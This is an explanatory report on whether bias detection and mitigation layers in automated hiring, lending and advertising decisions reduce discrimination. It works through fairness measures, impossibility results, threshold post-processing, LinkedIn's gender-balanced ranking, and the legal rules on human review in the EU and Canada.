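# Do bias detection and mitigation layers reduce discrimination in automated decisions?

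## What a bias layer does and how its effect is measured

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or scores or ranks people to inform those decisions, with or without a person signing them off. Employers, lenders, advertising platforms and public agencies use these systems to help determine who gets an interview, a loan or a job advert, or who is investigated for fraud. Some of these systems have treated groups unequally. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Amazon's hiring tool showed bias against women because few of the previously hired candidates in its data were women. Many legal systems forbid discrimination on traits such as sex, race or religion, which lawyers call protected characteristics.

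A bias layer is a component, separate from the decision model, that measures group differences in the model's output, changes the output to reduce them, or does both. Another way to address discrimination is human review, in which a person checks the system's recommendation and can change it. Some people trust the bias layer, some trust the reviewer, and some trust neither unless the organisation changes what the system is for. They disagree partly about facts and partly about which measure of discrimination to use, so the measures need to be explained first.

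### One application, from advert to decision

Waller and colleagues use a hiring system as their running example. A company trains a model on the applications of people it hired in the past, and the model predicts from a new application whether the candidate is a good fit. Candidates with a positive prediction get an interview. Suppose a 52-year-old woman applies.

Bias may have affected her chances before she applied, because the software that delivers adverts and makes recommendations influences who learns of a vacancy. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) describes a professional network whose software recommended women as contacts less often than men with similar success rates.

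Her application then goes to a model trained to reproduce labels, which here are records of past human judgements. If earlier recruiters or managers marked women down, the model learns to do the same, and it will look accurate when tested against those records. Fabris and colleagues consider labels the most critical place for measurement error in hiring data. They also cite experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications and found that black applicants heard back less often than otherwise identical white ones.

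If the company deleted sex and age from the data, it would still have proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic. An applicant's years of experience roughly indicate their age. Names and spoken languages in a CV can suggest a migration background, and voice timbre in a recorded interview can suggest sex.

The model produces a score, and someone at the company has chosen the threshold above which a candidate gets an interview. Even when it is the same for everyone, this threshold most disadvantages whichever group has many members scoring just below it. Finally, a recruiter receives the result. The recruiter may know something that the model does not, or may add a prejudice of their own. People also tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, and Waller and colleagues assume for their example that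 the recruiter adopts the model's classification. If the company rejects the woman, it never finds out how well she would have done, and the next version of the model learns from data that does not include her.

### Where a layer can sit

A layer can work on the training data before the model learns from it. Reweighting is one such method: the developer gives some training examples more weight than others so that the retrained model treats groups more equally. A layer can also sit after scoring and adjust the finished model's scores, thresholds or rankings, which researchers call post-processing. (A third family of methods alters the training procedure itself, but there the correction is part of the model and no separate layer exists.)

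The last place a bias layer can act is on live decisions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, distinguish methods that modify a decision-maker once, before deployment, from methods that operate while it runs. Most methods in the second group only detect unfairness, but a few intervene. *Fairness Shields* (2024) introduced the first procedure that intervenes, which monitors each decision of a deployed system and overrides as few as possible.

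Cano and colleagues illustrate such a shield with an advertising example. Two companies bid equally for a slot, so each should win about half the placements, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. After 100 placements, company A has had 40. If the next slot goes to company B, A's share becomes 40/101 and drops below the limit, so a simple shield flips that decision. This kind of shield does nothing until the limit is near and then takes full control. An energy shield instead flips decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the running share moves away from its target. Under one of the formulas the paper allows, three times the squared distance, the chance of a flip is 3% when A's share is 40% and 12% when it is 30%. The energy shield keeps the long-run share on target if the underlying decision process stays fixed, but the guarantees weaken if someone retrains the model. In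 hiring, a shield like this can change an applicant's result because of earlier decisions about other applicants, regardless of her merits.

Detection and mitigation are separate jobs at each of these points. A detector only reports a gap, and somebody has to act on the report before anything changes. Mitigation requires choosing a measure to improve, and that choice matters more than it may seem.

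### Four measures from one set of decisions

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. We assume perfect knowledge of who could do the job, which no employer has in practice. The system flags some applicants as unsuitable and rejects them.

| | A: unsuitable | A: suitable | B: unsuitable | B: suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 150 | 50 |
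| Not flagged | 40 | 380 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 250 | 250 |

From these counts anyone can compute the usual fairness measures, formulas that compare outcomes or errors between groups.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | not flagged ÷ everyone | 420/500 = 84% | 300/500 = 60% |
| False positive rate | suitable but flagged ÷ all suitable | 20/400 = 5% | 50/250 = 20% |
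| False positive share | suitable but flagged ÷ everyone | 20/500 = 4% | 50/500 = 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | suitable but flagged ÷ all flagged | 20/80 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% |

The selection ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the other's, is 60/84, or 0.71. A suitable person in group B is four times as likely to be rejected as a suitable person in group A. As a share of everyone in the group, wrongful rejections are two and a half times as common in B. A flag is equally reliable in both groups. Using correct figures, the company could publish the equal reliability of its flags as proof of equal treatment, and a rejected applicant could sue over the fourfold difference in how often suitable people are rejected.

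The false positive share depends on how many suitable people a group contains, so it can be small in a group with few suitable people even when the system rejects most of those suitable people.

The denominators are easy to confuse. Waller and colleagues describe the false positive rate as incorrect positives divided by all positive classifications, which is the quantity in the last row. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the standard definition, which divides incorrect positives by the number of people whose true outcome is negative. Confusing the two would hide a fourfold gap in this pool. Which result counts as "positive" also matters. In the table it is the flag, an adverse result, but in much of the hiring literature it is the interview.

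### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has long used the selection ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 1978) treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented system's ratio of 0.71 falls below that threshold. A mitigation layer that removed 36 of group B's 200 flags would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8.

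Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure fails the test can still defend it by validating it, which means showing that it relates to job performance. The employer should still prefer an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact. This reflects the idea of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

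The 0.8 threshold is not strict. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. With 25 applicants per group, selecting 21 from one and 15 from the other gives the same ratio of 0.71, but the difference could be due to chance. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the selection rates were the same with 500 applicants per group. The ratio is also a poor measure when adverse decisions are rare. If a welfare agency flagged 1% of one group and 4% of another for investigation, the ratio of the shares not flagged (96% to 99%) would be 0.97, even though the second group was investigated at four times the rate.

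The rule has quickly lost its federal standing. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how adverse-impact assessment applies to hiring tools that use AI. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment title of the Civil Rights Act. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from federal hiring rules. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned that the opinion does not give employers permission to stop monitoring selection tools. Researchers still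 use the ratio, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as a general convention across the field.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

When the groups' true rates differ, no layer can equalise every row of the table, except in special cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for systems that give each person a probability score. Call the people who truly have the property in question (here, being unsuitable) the positive class, and their share of a group its base rate. The theorem concerns three conditions:

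- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group who receive a given score, that fraction really belongs to the positive class. Of those scored 0.3, 30% are unsuitable, in A and in B.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Suitable people have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Unsuitable people have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that people with identical recorded features are either all positive or all negative.

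The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. Let y be the average score of those members and x the average score of the rest. Calibration forces the group's average score to equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 − y + x). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the two groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a method that approximately meets all three conditions needs approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human reviewers.

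For yes-or-no flags, Chouldechova derived the conflict from one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of unsuitable people whom the system misses. In the invented pool, PPV is 75% and FNR is 40% in both groups. The equation gives an FPR of 5% for group A (0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6) and 20% for group B (1 × 1/3 × 0.6), a fourfold gap caused only by the difference in base rates.

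The result requires that base rates differ and that PPV be equal across the groups and strictly between 0 and 100%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates it with a perfect classifier as the only exception besides equal base rates, which is slightly too strong for flags. A system that never flags anyone wrongly but misses 40% of unsuitable people in each group is also an exception, because it equalises all three quantities.

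A different model has equal error rates, flagging 60% of unsuitable people and 10% of suitable people in each group. The selection ratio rises to 0.81 and passes the four-fifths test, but 40 of the 100 flags in group A are now wrong (40%), compared with 25 of the 175 in group B (14%). A recruiter who knew this would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the applicant's group.

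Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates, which Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, traces to the same imbalance. When base rates differ, a system with equal error rates can flag both groups at the same rate only if it flags suitable and unsuitable people equally often, which makes the flag useless. Perfect prediction would not resolve this conflict. A flawless screen of the invented pool would pass 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, which is worse than the flawed system's ratio.

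The best-known real case is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. Recorded reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With those base rates, even a tool with equal positive predictive value (PPV) and equal miss rates for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

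One reply is that base rates are not fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to how the system classifies them. A designer can then equalise the error rates and use rewards to bring the base rates together, which removes the conflict. But if complying is harder for one group, this works only if the same classification has different consequences for each group, which is another form of inequality.

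An organisation therefore has to choose a fairness measure, and the choice should depend on how the system is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false positive rates for detention decisions, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with one threshold.

All of this assumes that the true rates are known. In practice, "unsuitable" usually means that somebody recorded a poor rating, and if the raters were biased, their bias affects every row of the table except the selection rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured with data from an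 audit study, which directly tests how employers treat comparable applicants.

### What a fair test would compare

Measuring a layer's effect requires a comparison as well as a formula. The layer and a reviewer can each be present or absent, which gives four arrangements.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **No layer** | No check | Reviewer alone |
| **Layer** | Layer alone | Both |

A fair test would send comparable applicants through all four arrangements, preferably by random assignment. Each arrangement would use the same decision model and have the same number of interviews to give out, and the test would compute the same measures on the final decisions. The difference between using the layer alone and using no check is the layer's effect on the software. For a company whose recruiters read the output, the relevant difference is between using both the layer and a reviewer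 and using a reviewer alone, which may be larger or smaller. Comparing the layer alone with a reviewer alone shows whether the layer does better than a person.

A layer's effect should be measured on final decisions because the selection ratios of successive stages multiply. If a layer raises the ratio at the shortlist from 0.71 to 0.9, and a recruiter then picks from the shortlist at a ratio of 0.8, the ratio for the whole process is 0.72, close to the 0.71 the software produced without the layer. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) analyzes a similar two-stage model, interview and then hiring, and includes a case in which the second stage cancels a correction made at the first. The EEOC guidelines also start with the whole process. If it shows no adverse impact overall, the agencies ordinarily take no action over its individual components.

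All four arrangements include the software. An employer deciding whether to buy it also needs a fifth for comparison, in which recruiters work without it. Fabris and colleagues consider it an open question whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than such low-tech alternatives, and if so, which kinds can.

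## The case for a separate technical layer

Supporters of technical correction usually start from the difficulty of establishing why a person made a decision. A recruiter who turns down a woman can hide the reason from a court, or can sincerely give a reason that played no part. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) build their argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* on this problem of proof, drawing on psychology experiments in which people misreported their own motives. Bibb Latané and John Darley, for example, found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, though they insisted afterwards that the others had made no difference.

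An investigator can test a model by running it, even though, as Kleinberg and colleagues concede, nobody can work out what it will decide by reading its code. She can change one entry in an application, leave the rest alone and see whether the score changes. She can do this for every applicant on file and get the same answers a week later, whereas recruiters cannot reconsider an application as if they had never seen it.

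The investigator can also trace where a gap between groups comes from. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that scores applicants from the learning program that built it from past data. People choose what the learning program predicts (a salesperson's revenue, for example), which inputs it receives and whose records it learns from. Each choice can create a gap, and the investigator can test each one separately. If none of them explains the gap, it probably comes from outside the decision, for instance from unequal schooling.

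These advantages depend on regulation that requires companies to store the training data and every component of the system and to open them to examination. Without such rules, according to the article, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. It also attributes biased algorithms to the people who build them, so regulators would have to scrutinise their choices.

The article reports that an algorithm ranking New York defendants by risk could in principle have let judges jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime, and that black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most. That gain would come from better prediction, with no bias layer involved. The argument most directly supports a layer that measures bias. The case for a layer that also changes decisions rests on the further claim that an engineer can affect every later decision by changing a threshold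 once, whereas an employer has to persuade recruiters one at a time. Whether that change reduces discrimination depends on how the engineer picks the threshold.

### Choosing thresholds from error curves

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the standard method, which uses an existing model's score without changing the model. An engineer needs past records of people's scores, groups and true outcomes to set up the layer. Once it is running, the layer needs only a person's score and group.

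The engineer first calculates the error rates that each possible threshold would produce in each group. Suppose the system in the invented pool of 1,000 applicants gives everyone a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags those who score 60 or more. The row for 60 below shows the system's original results, and the other rows show the results other thresholds would have produced.

| Flag scores of at least | A: suitable people flagged | A: unsuitable people flagged | B: suitable people flagged | B: unsuitable people flagged |
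|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 40% | 12% | 52% |
| 60 | 5% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 50 | 12% | 72% | 32% | 72% |
| 40 | 18% | 78% | 42% | 80% |

Each threshold gives a group one point on a graph, with the share of suitable people wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of unsuitable people correctly flagged on the vertical axis. A line through these points is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows every combination of error rates that a threshold can reach. Here A's curve lies above B's. When 12% of suitable people in each group are wrongly flagged, the score correctly flags 72% of unsuitable people in A but only 52% in B, so it is a better predictor for A.

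One possible target is equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues define as giving people who deserve the good outcome the same chance of getting it in every group. In this pool, that means flagging the same share of suitable people in each group. A threshold of 50 for A and 70 for B flags 12% of suitable people in both. Other pairs of thresholds would also equalise the rates, and the method picks the pair that minimises the company's total loss, given how much it loses from each kind of mistake. The pair used here keeps the number of interviews at 720.

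Equalised odds is a stricter target that requires both error rates to match. The engineer needs a point on both curves, but these meet only where the system flags nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomisation. If the company lowers A's threshold to 40, it flags 18% of suitable and 78% of unsuitable people in that group. Cancelling a third of those flags by lottery reduces the rates to 12% and 52%, the same as B's at a threshold of 70. In the general version, each group can have two thresholds, with a lottery for people who score between them.

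| | One threshold | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, A / B | 60 / 60 | 50 / 70 | 40 with lottery / 70 |
| Suitable people rejected, A / B | 20 / 50 | 48 / 30 | 48 / 30 |
| Unsuitable people passed, A / B | 40 / 100 | 28 / 120 | 48 / 120 |
| All mistakes | 210 | 226 | 246 |
| Interviews | 720 | 720 | 740 |

The fourfold gap in wrongful rejections is gone. An additional 20 suitable people in B get an interview, but an additional 28 suitable people in A lose one. Under equalised odds, the lottery also discards some of the score's information about A, so the system performs as badly for A as for B.

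Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in these drawbacks. With a single threshold, the group that the model predicts badly is harmed by its errors but can't improve the model. Under their targets, the company also loses out when predictions are poor, which gives it a reason to collect better data about that group. In the invented pool, though, suitable applicants in A are worse off as well.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested its method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected characteristic. The benchmark was a lender that set a separate threshold for each racial group purely to maximise profit. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of that profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under equal selection rates. Among people who would not have defaulted, black people found it much harder to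 qualify under the single threshold than white or Asian people did.

The paper advises companies to use the correction only when they can no longer invest in better inputs and more data. The correction also requires a reliable record of the true outcome, and meeting its target does not prove that a model is fair. A model that uses race, or a stand-in for it, to sharpen its predictions can produce the same statistics as a model that uses only income, in a setting where income determines repayment and happens to differ by race. No test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two.

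### Correcting after training or during it

Hardt and colleagues proved that a layer that works only on scores can do nearly as well as a model trained to be fair from the start, provided the score is good. Their bound depends on d, the largest difference between the error rates of the score and those of the best possible score, at any threshold and in any group. If each mistake is assigned a loss of at most 1 unit, the average loss from the corrected decisions is at most 2√2 × d higher than from the best decisions that satisfy equalised odds. When d is one percentage point, the difference is at most about 0.03 units per decision.

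*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen when the condition fails. Its example is a model with two inputs, a person's group and one other fact. In one version, group matches the outcome 95% of the time and the other fact matches it 90% of the time. A model that simply minimises mistakes will use group and ignore the other fact, so its yes-or-no output reveals only which group someone belongs to. A layer that has to equalise the error rates cannot use that output, so it will be wrong half the time. A model that used only the other fact would be wrong 10% of the time, with equal error rates in both groups.

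A graded probability would have preserved the information from both inputs, so the layer could have recovered the better answer. But Woodworth and colleagues show that even a graded score can fail if the developer restricts how many inputs the model may use. They recommend building the fairness target into training, then using fresh data to correct any remaining discrimination.

Many researchers assumed that post-processing was inferior and published methods meant to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested those methods and found two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers had often required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. They had also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could outperform post-processing because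 its underlying model was more accurate.

Cruz and Hardt fixed the first fault by giving post-processing the same tolerance as its rivals. They fixed the second by reversing the fairness correction, a step they call unprocessing. They took a model trained to be fair and chose new group thresholds purely for accuracy, which showed how good its underlying scores were. For each dataset, they trained 1,000 models, using four standard model types alone and combined with five fairness methods. They picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, without considering fairness, and post-processed it to a range of tolerances. They then compared the results with all 1,000 models on data held back from training.

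Across 11 evaluations and more than 11,000 models, post-processing this single model matched or beat every other method, within the margin of statistical error. It also took little computing time, whereas one of the stronger training methods took about ten times as long to run as ordinary training. Allowing a small gap in error rates can also remove the need for lotteries, as it did in an example where Cruz and Hardt allowed a gap of five percentage points.

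This answers Woodworth and colleagues for the data that Cruz and Hardt used, where good models probably come close to the best possible score. The other fairness methods can still help. In three of the five main prediction tasks, one of them helped produce the model with the most accurate scores, and the layer then worked on those scores. That method altered the training data in two of these tasks and was built into training in the third.

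The main tasks used American census survey records to predict outcomes such as income, commuting time and employment, with race as the protected characteristic. None used text or images. Because the test records came from the same surveys as the training records, the study could not show whether a correction still works when the population changes. It also assumed that the recorded outcomes were true and that equal error rates were the goal. For an organisation that accepts both assumptions and has good scores from tabular data, the study is strong evidence that a separate layer works at least as well as methods built into training.

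### LinkedIn's recruiter search

In 2018, LinkedIn added a layer of this general kind to the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe it as the first large-scale fairness framework deployed in hiring. A recruiter's search can match thousands of members, and a model ranks them by how likely the search is to end in a hire. Few recruiters read the whole list, so the order affects which candidates they see.

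The layer reorders the list so that its gender mix follows that of all the members who match the search. At each position, it multiplies each gender's share of those members by the number of places so far, then rounds down to get a minimum for that gender and up to get a maximum. If 40% of the matching members are women, for example, the first four places should include one or two women. If either gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum.

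Suppose the four highest-scoring candidates are men and the fifth is a woman. Men take the first two places. Because 40% of three is 1.2, the top three should include at least one woman, so the highest-scoring woman moves up from fifth to third. A man takes fourth place. The list needs a second woman by fifth place, so the man with the fourth-highest score drops out of the top five.

In a three-week A/B test, LinkedIn randomly gave half of several hundred thousand users the reordered lists and the other half the ordinary ones. The share of searches in which both genders met their minimum at every position rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the less well represented gender had on average about 77% of its target share under the ordinary ranking and about 99% under the new one. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively did not change significantly.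 LinkedIn then extended the layer to all users of the tool worldwide.

Recruiters made the choices in both halves of the trial, so it compared reviewers using the layer with reviewers alone, which few studies do. But Geyik and colleagues measured the gender mix of the lists, not of the people recruiters chose. They reported the total number of messages without a breakdown by recipients' gender, and they did not report hires. The gender figures would be just as good if recruiters passed over the women whom the layer had moved up the list. The layer's target also reflects any bias in the search criteria. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience, the list will match the gender mix of the people who have it.

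LinkedIn's engineers placed the correction after scoring so that the same component would work with any ranking model and could stay in place when the model was replaced. LinkedIn also applies business rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work for the recruiter's company, and these rules could undo a correction made earlier.

By 2023 LinkedIn had changed how it classified its 2018 reordering. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) separates equal treatment by the model from fair outcomes for the product's users. When a model allocates something scarce, the paper's default test of equal treatment is predictive parity, which requires a given score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. The reordering goes beyond that test, so the paper classes it as a measure to achieve fair outcomes, which product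 teams should decide on and monitor.

They admit that predictive parity can preserve existing inequalities and say they consciously chose to accept this. A group that has rarely used the site will have few recorded successes, so its members will get low scores even if some are well qualified. To remedy this, they suggest setting aside a small portion of sessions, perhaps 5%, in which the site shows people whom the model may be underrating and learns from the response.

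A LinkedIn case study concerns a feature that recommends other members' profiles. Women with a given score went on to form more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating women. LinkedIn requires engineers to look for the cause first and then try remedies that do not use gender, such as better data or additional inputs. They may use gender only as a last resort, and then preferably in post-processing, where the correction's effect is easiest to see. In this case, the engineers tried a wide range of other methods before resorting to gender.

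That requires knowing people's gender. By 2023 more than 10 million members had volunteered some information about their identity, but LinkedIn already had more than 630 million members in 2019. LinkedIn will measure gaps using group data that is deliberately blurred to protect privacy. It refuses to use such data to correct scores, because doing so would mean knowingly giving some people the wrong score.

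### Are different thresholds themselves discrimination?

A layer that sets a different threshold for each group treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, which is what discrimination law most clearly forbids. Waller and colleagues consider every mitigation method that uses such characteristics a legal risk. They consider post-processing especially risky because it often changes individual results directly.

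The invented pool shows how strong the complaint can be. When the company moves from one threshold to thresholds of 50 and 70, it newly rejects 40 people in A, who scored between 50 and 60, and newly accepts 40 people in B, who scored between 60 and 70. Of the 40 people it newly rejects, 28 are suitable, compared with 20 of the 40 it newly accepts. A rejected applicant from A could point out that people with worse scores got interviews because of their group, and that he was more likely to be able to do the job, according to the company's own records.

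In the United States his claim would be one of disparate treatment, and accurate statistics are no defence to it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that an employer may not penalise women even if women do leave the workforce more often. Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting hiring test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Britain, according to Waller and colleagues, changing an outcome because of a protected characteristic is unlawful except in special cases of "positive action", which usually means encouragement or support and seldom a changed decision. American law has allowed some affirmative action, but the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. The Office of Legal Counsel added to the difficulty in 2026 with an opinion that attacks the doctrine that gave employers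 a legal reason to close gaps, but leaves the ban on unequal treatment in place.

The best reply is that ignoring a characteristic can itself build in bias. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than the students deserve. A college's model that has no information about race weighs letters the same way for every student. A model that has this information can learn from later grades that these students do better than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions to match. Kleinberg and colleagues think the law could be more permissive about using race this way if regulators policed the human choices behind the model, though they acknowledge that current law is unclear.

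This reply justifies using race or sex only to make a prediction more accurate, as LinkedIn did for the women its model underrated. It doesn't justify the new thresholds in the invented pool, where a flag was equally reliable in both groups and the new thresholds increased the total number of mistakes. Hardt and colleagues accept that in some situations their correction amounts to a kind of affirmative action, and defend it as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker. That may be a good moral argument, but the law would have to permit using race or sex for something other than accurate prediction. LinkedIn makes the same distinction and bars affirmative action from its equal-treatment corrections.

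A company can reduce the legal risk by using group data only in training, for example through reweighting, so that the finished model applies one rule to everyone. But it then loses the option that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. The legal objection to hiring pass marks that vary by race or sex seems to hold in both the United States and Britain, whatever the method's technical merits.

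### How common post-processing is

Nobody has a reliable count of the companies that use these layers, and Waller and colleagues found it unclear whether organisations use bias mitigation methods in real decisions at all. Public code offers a partial view. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used at least one of 13 software libraries for detecting or reducing bias. About 71% of the projects were tutorials or experiments. Among the 60 that addressed a practical problem, such as credit approval or predicting whether patients would stay in treatment, post-processing made up 17.2% of the mitigation, methods built into training 44.8%, and changes to the training data 37.9%.

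The sample is small and leaves out private systems such as LinkedIn's search or Meta's correction of advert delivery. Still, developers in the sample used post-processing least, although it is the simplest of the three methods to add and did at least as well as the others in Cruz and Hardt's tests. Das and colleagues also read more than 4,000 issue reports and comments about the libraries and found that developers struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting and often asked which method to use.

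## The case for human review

A bias layer changes a group's results without adding any information about the people in it. In the invented pool, the equal-opportunity correction accepted another 40 people in group B, of whom 20 were suitable. The layer had only their scores and their group, so it could not accept the suitable 20 without accepting the rest. A reviewer who could tell which people were suitable would have interviewed only those 20.

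Supporters of human review believe that people can often correct unfair decisions because they can find out things the model never had as inputs. Suppose a 52-year-old applicant's CV shows three years without a job, and the model lowers her score for it. A recruiter who phones her may learn that she was caring for a parent and kept her professional licence up to date. Or the recruiter may see in the file that the software misread a date and turned twelve years of experience into two. A layer that adjusts thresholds takes the model's inputs as they are, so it would leave both problems in place.

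The phone call also lets the applicant explain her record and dispute the reasoning, which may matter to her even if she doesn't get the interview. If a named person makes the decision, a manager or a court can ask that person to justify it.

The problem of proof that Kleinberg and colleagues raised applies to the last point, since a recruiter's stated reason may not be the real one. Supporters can reply that an applicant can at least challenge a stated reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) supports human oversight but warns organisations against using a reviewer to deflect accountability for what the system does. It considers simply adding a reviewer to the process unlikely to prevent harmful decisions.

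Whether human review reduces discrimination also depends on who benefits from the extra information reviewers gather. A recruiter who phones men about gaps in their CVs but rejects women with the same gaps would make the system's bias worse. The case for review therefore assumes that reviewers have the time to look into cases and the authority to disagree with the system, and that they are similarly willing to do both for every group.

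### How the law requires it

European law reflects much of this argument. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bars organisations from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even when an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

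A company can avoid the ban by having someone review each decision, so it matters what counts as a review. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance* summarises EU guidelines that require the reviewer to consider factors other than the software's recommendation and rule out token reviews. The Dutch data protection authority published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers must consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use. Supporters of human review make a similar argument, that the reviewer is useful because she has information the model lacks.

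In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its deactivation of drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which worked on the case. Uber had deactivated accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customer ratings were low. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning money on the platform. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

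The Dutch regulator fined Uber for automatically blocking drivers from 2018 to 2022, a practice it accepts Uber has since stopped, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Uber has appealed. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

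The authority did not need to show that Uber's software treated any group of drivers worse than another, or that a reviewer would have decided differently. Article 22 protects people from decisions made without human involvement, whether or not the outcome is discriminatory. That protection may weaken. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposed text would let an organisation automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

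The EU's AI Act instead regulates how the system is designed. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. The GDPR already applies to the screening software that employers in the EU use.

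Canada's federal government requires human review when an automated decision has high stakes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by the likely impact of their decisions. In the 2023 version, software may decide alone at the two lower levels, where the effects are usually reversible. At the two higher levels, where the effects can be difficult or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Even then, departments must test data and models for unintended bias before launch and monitor outcomes afterwards.

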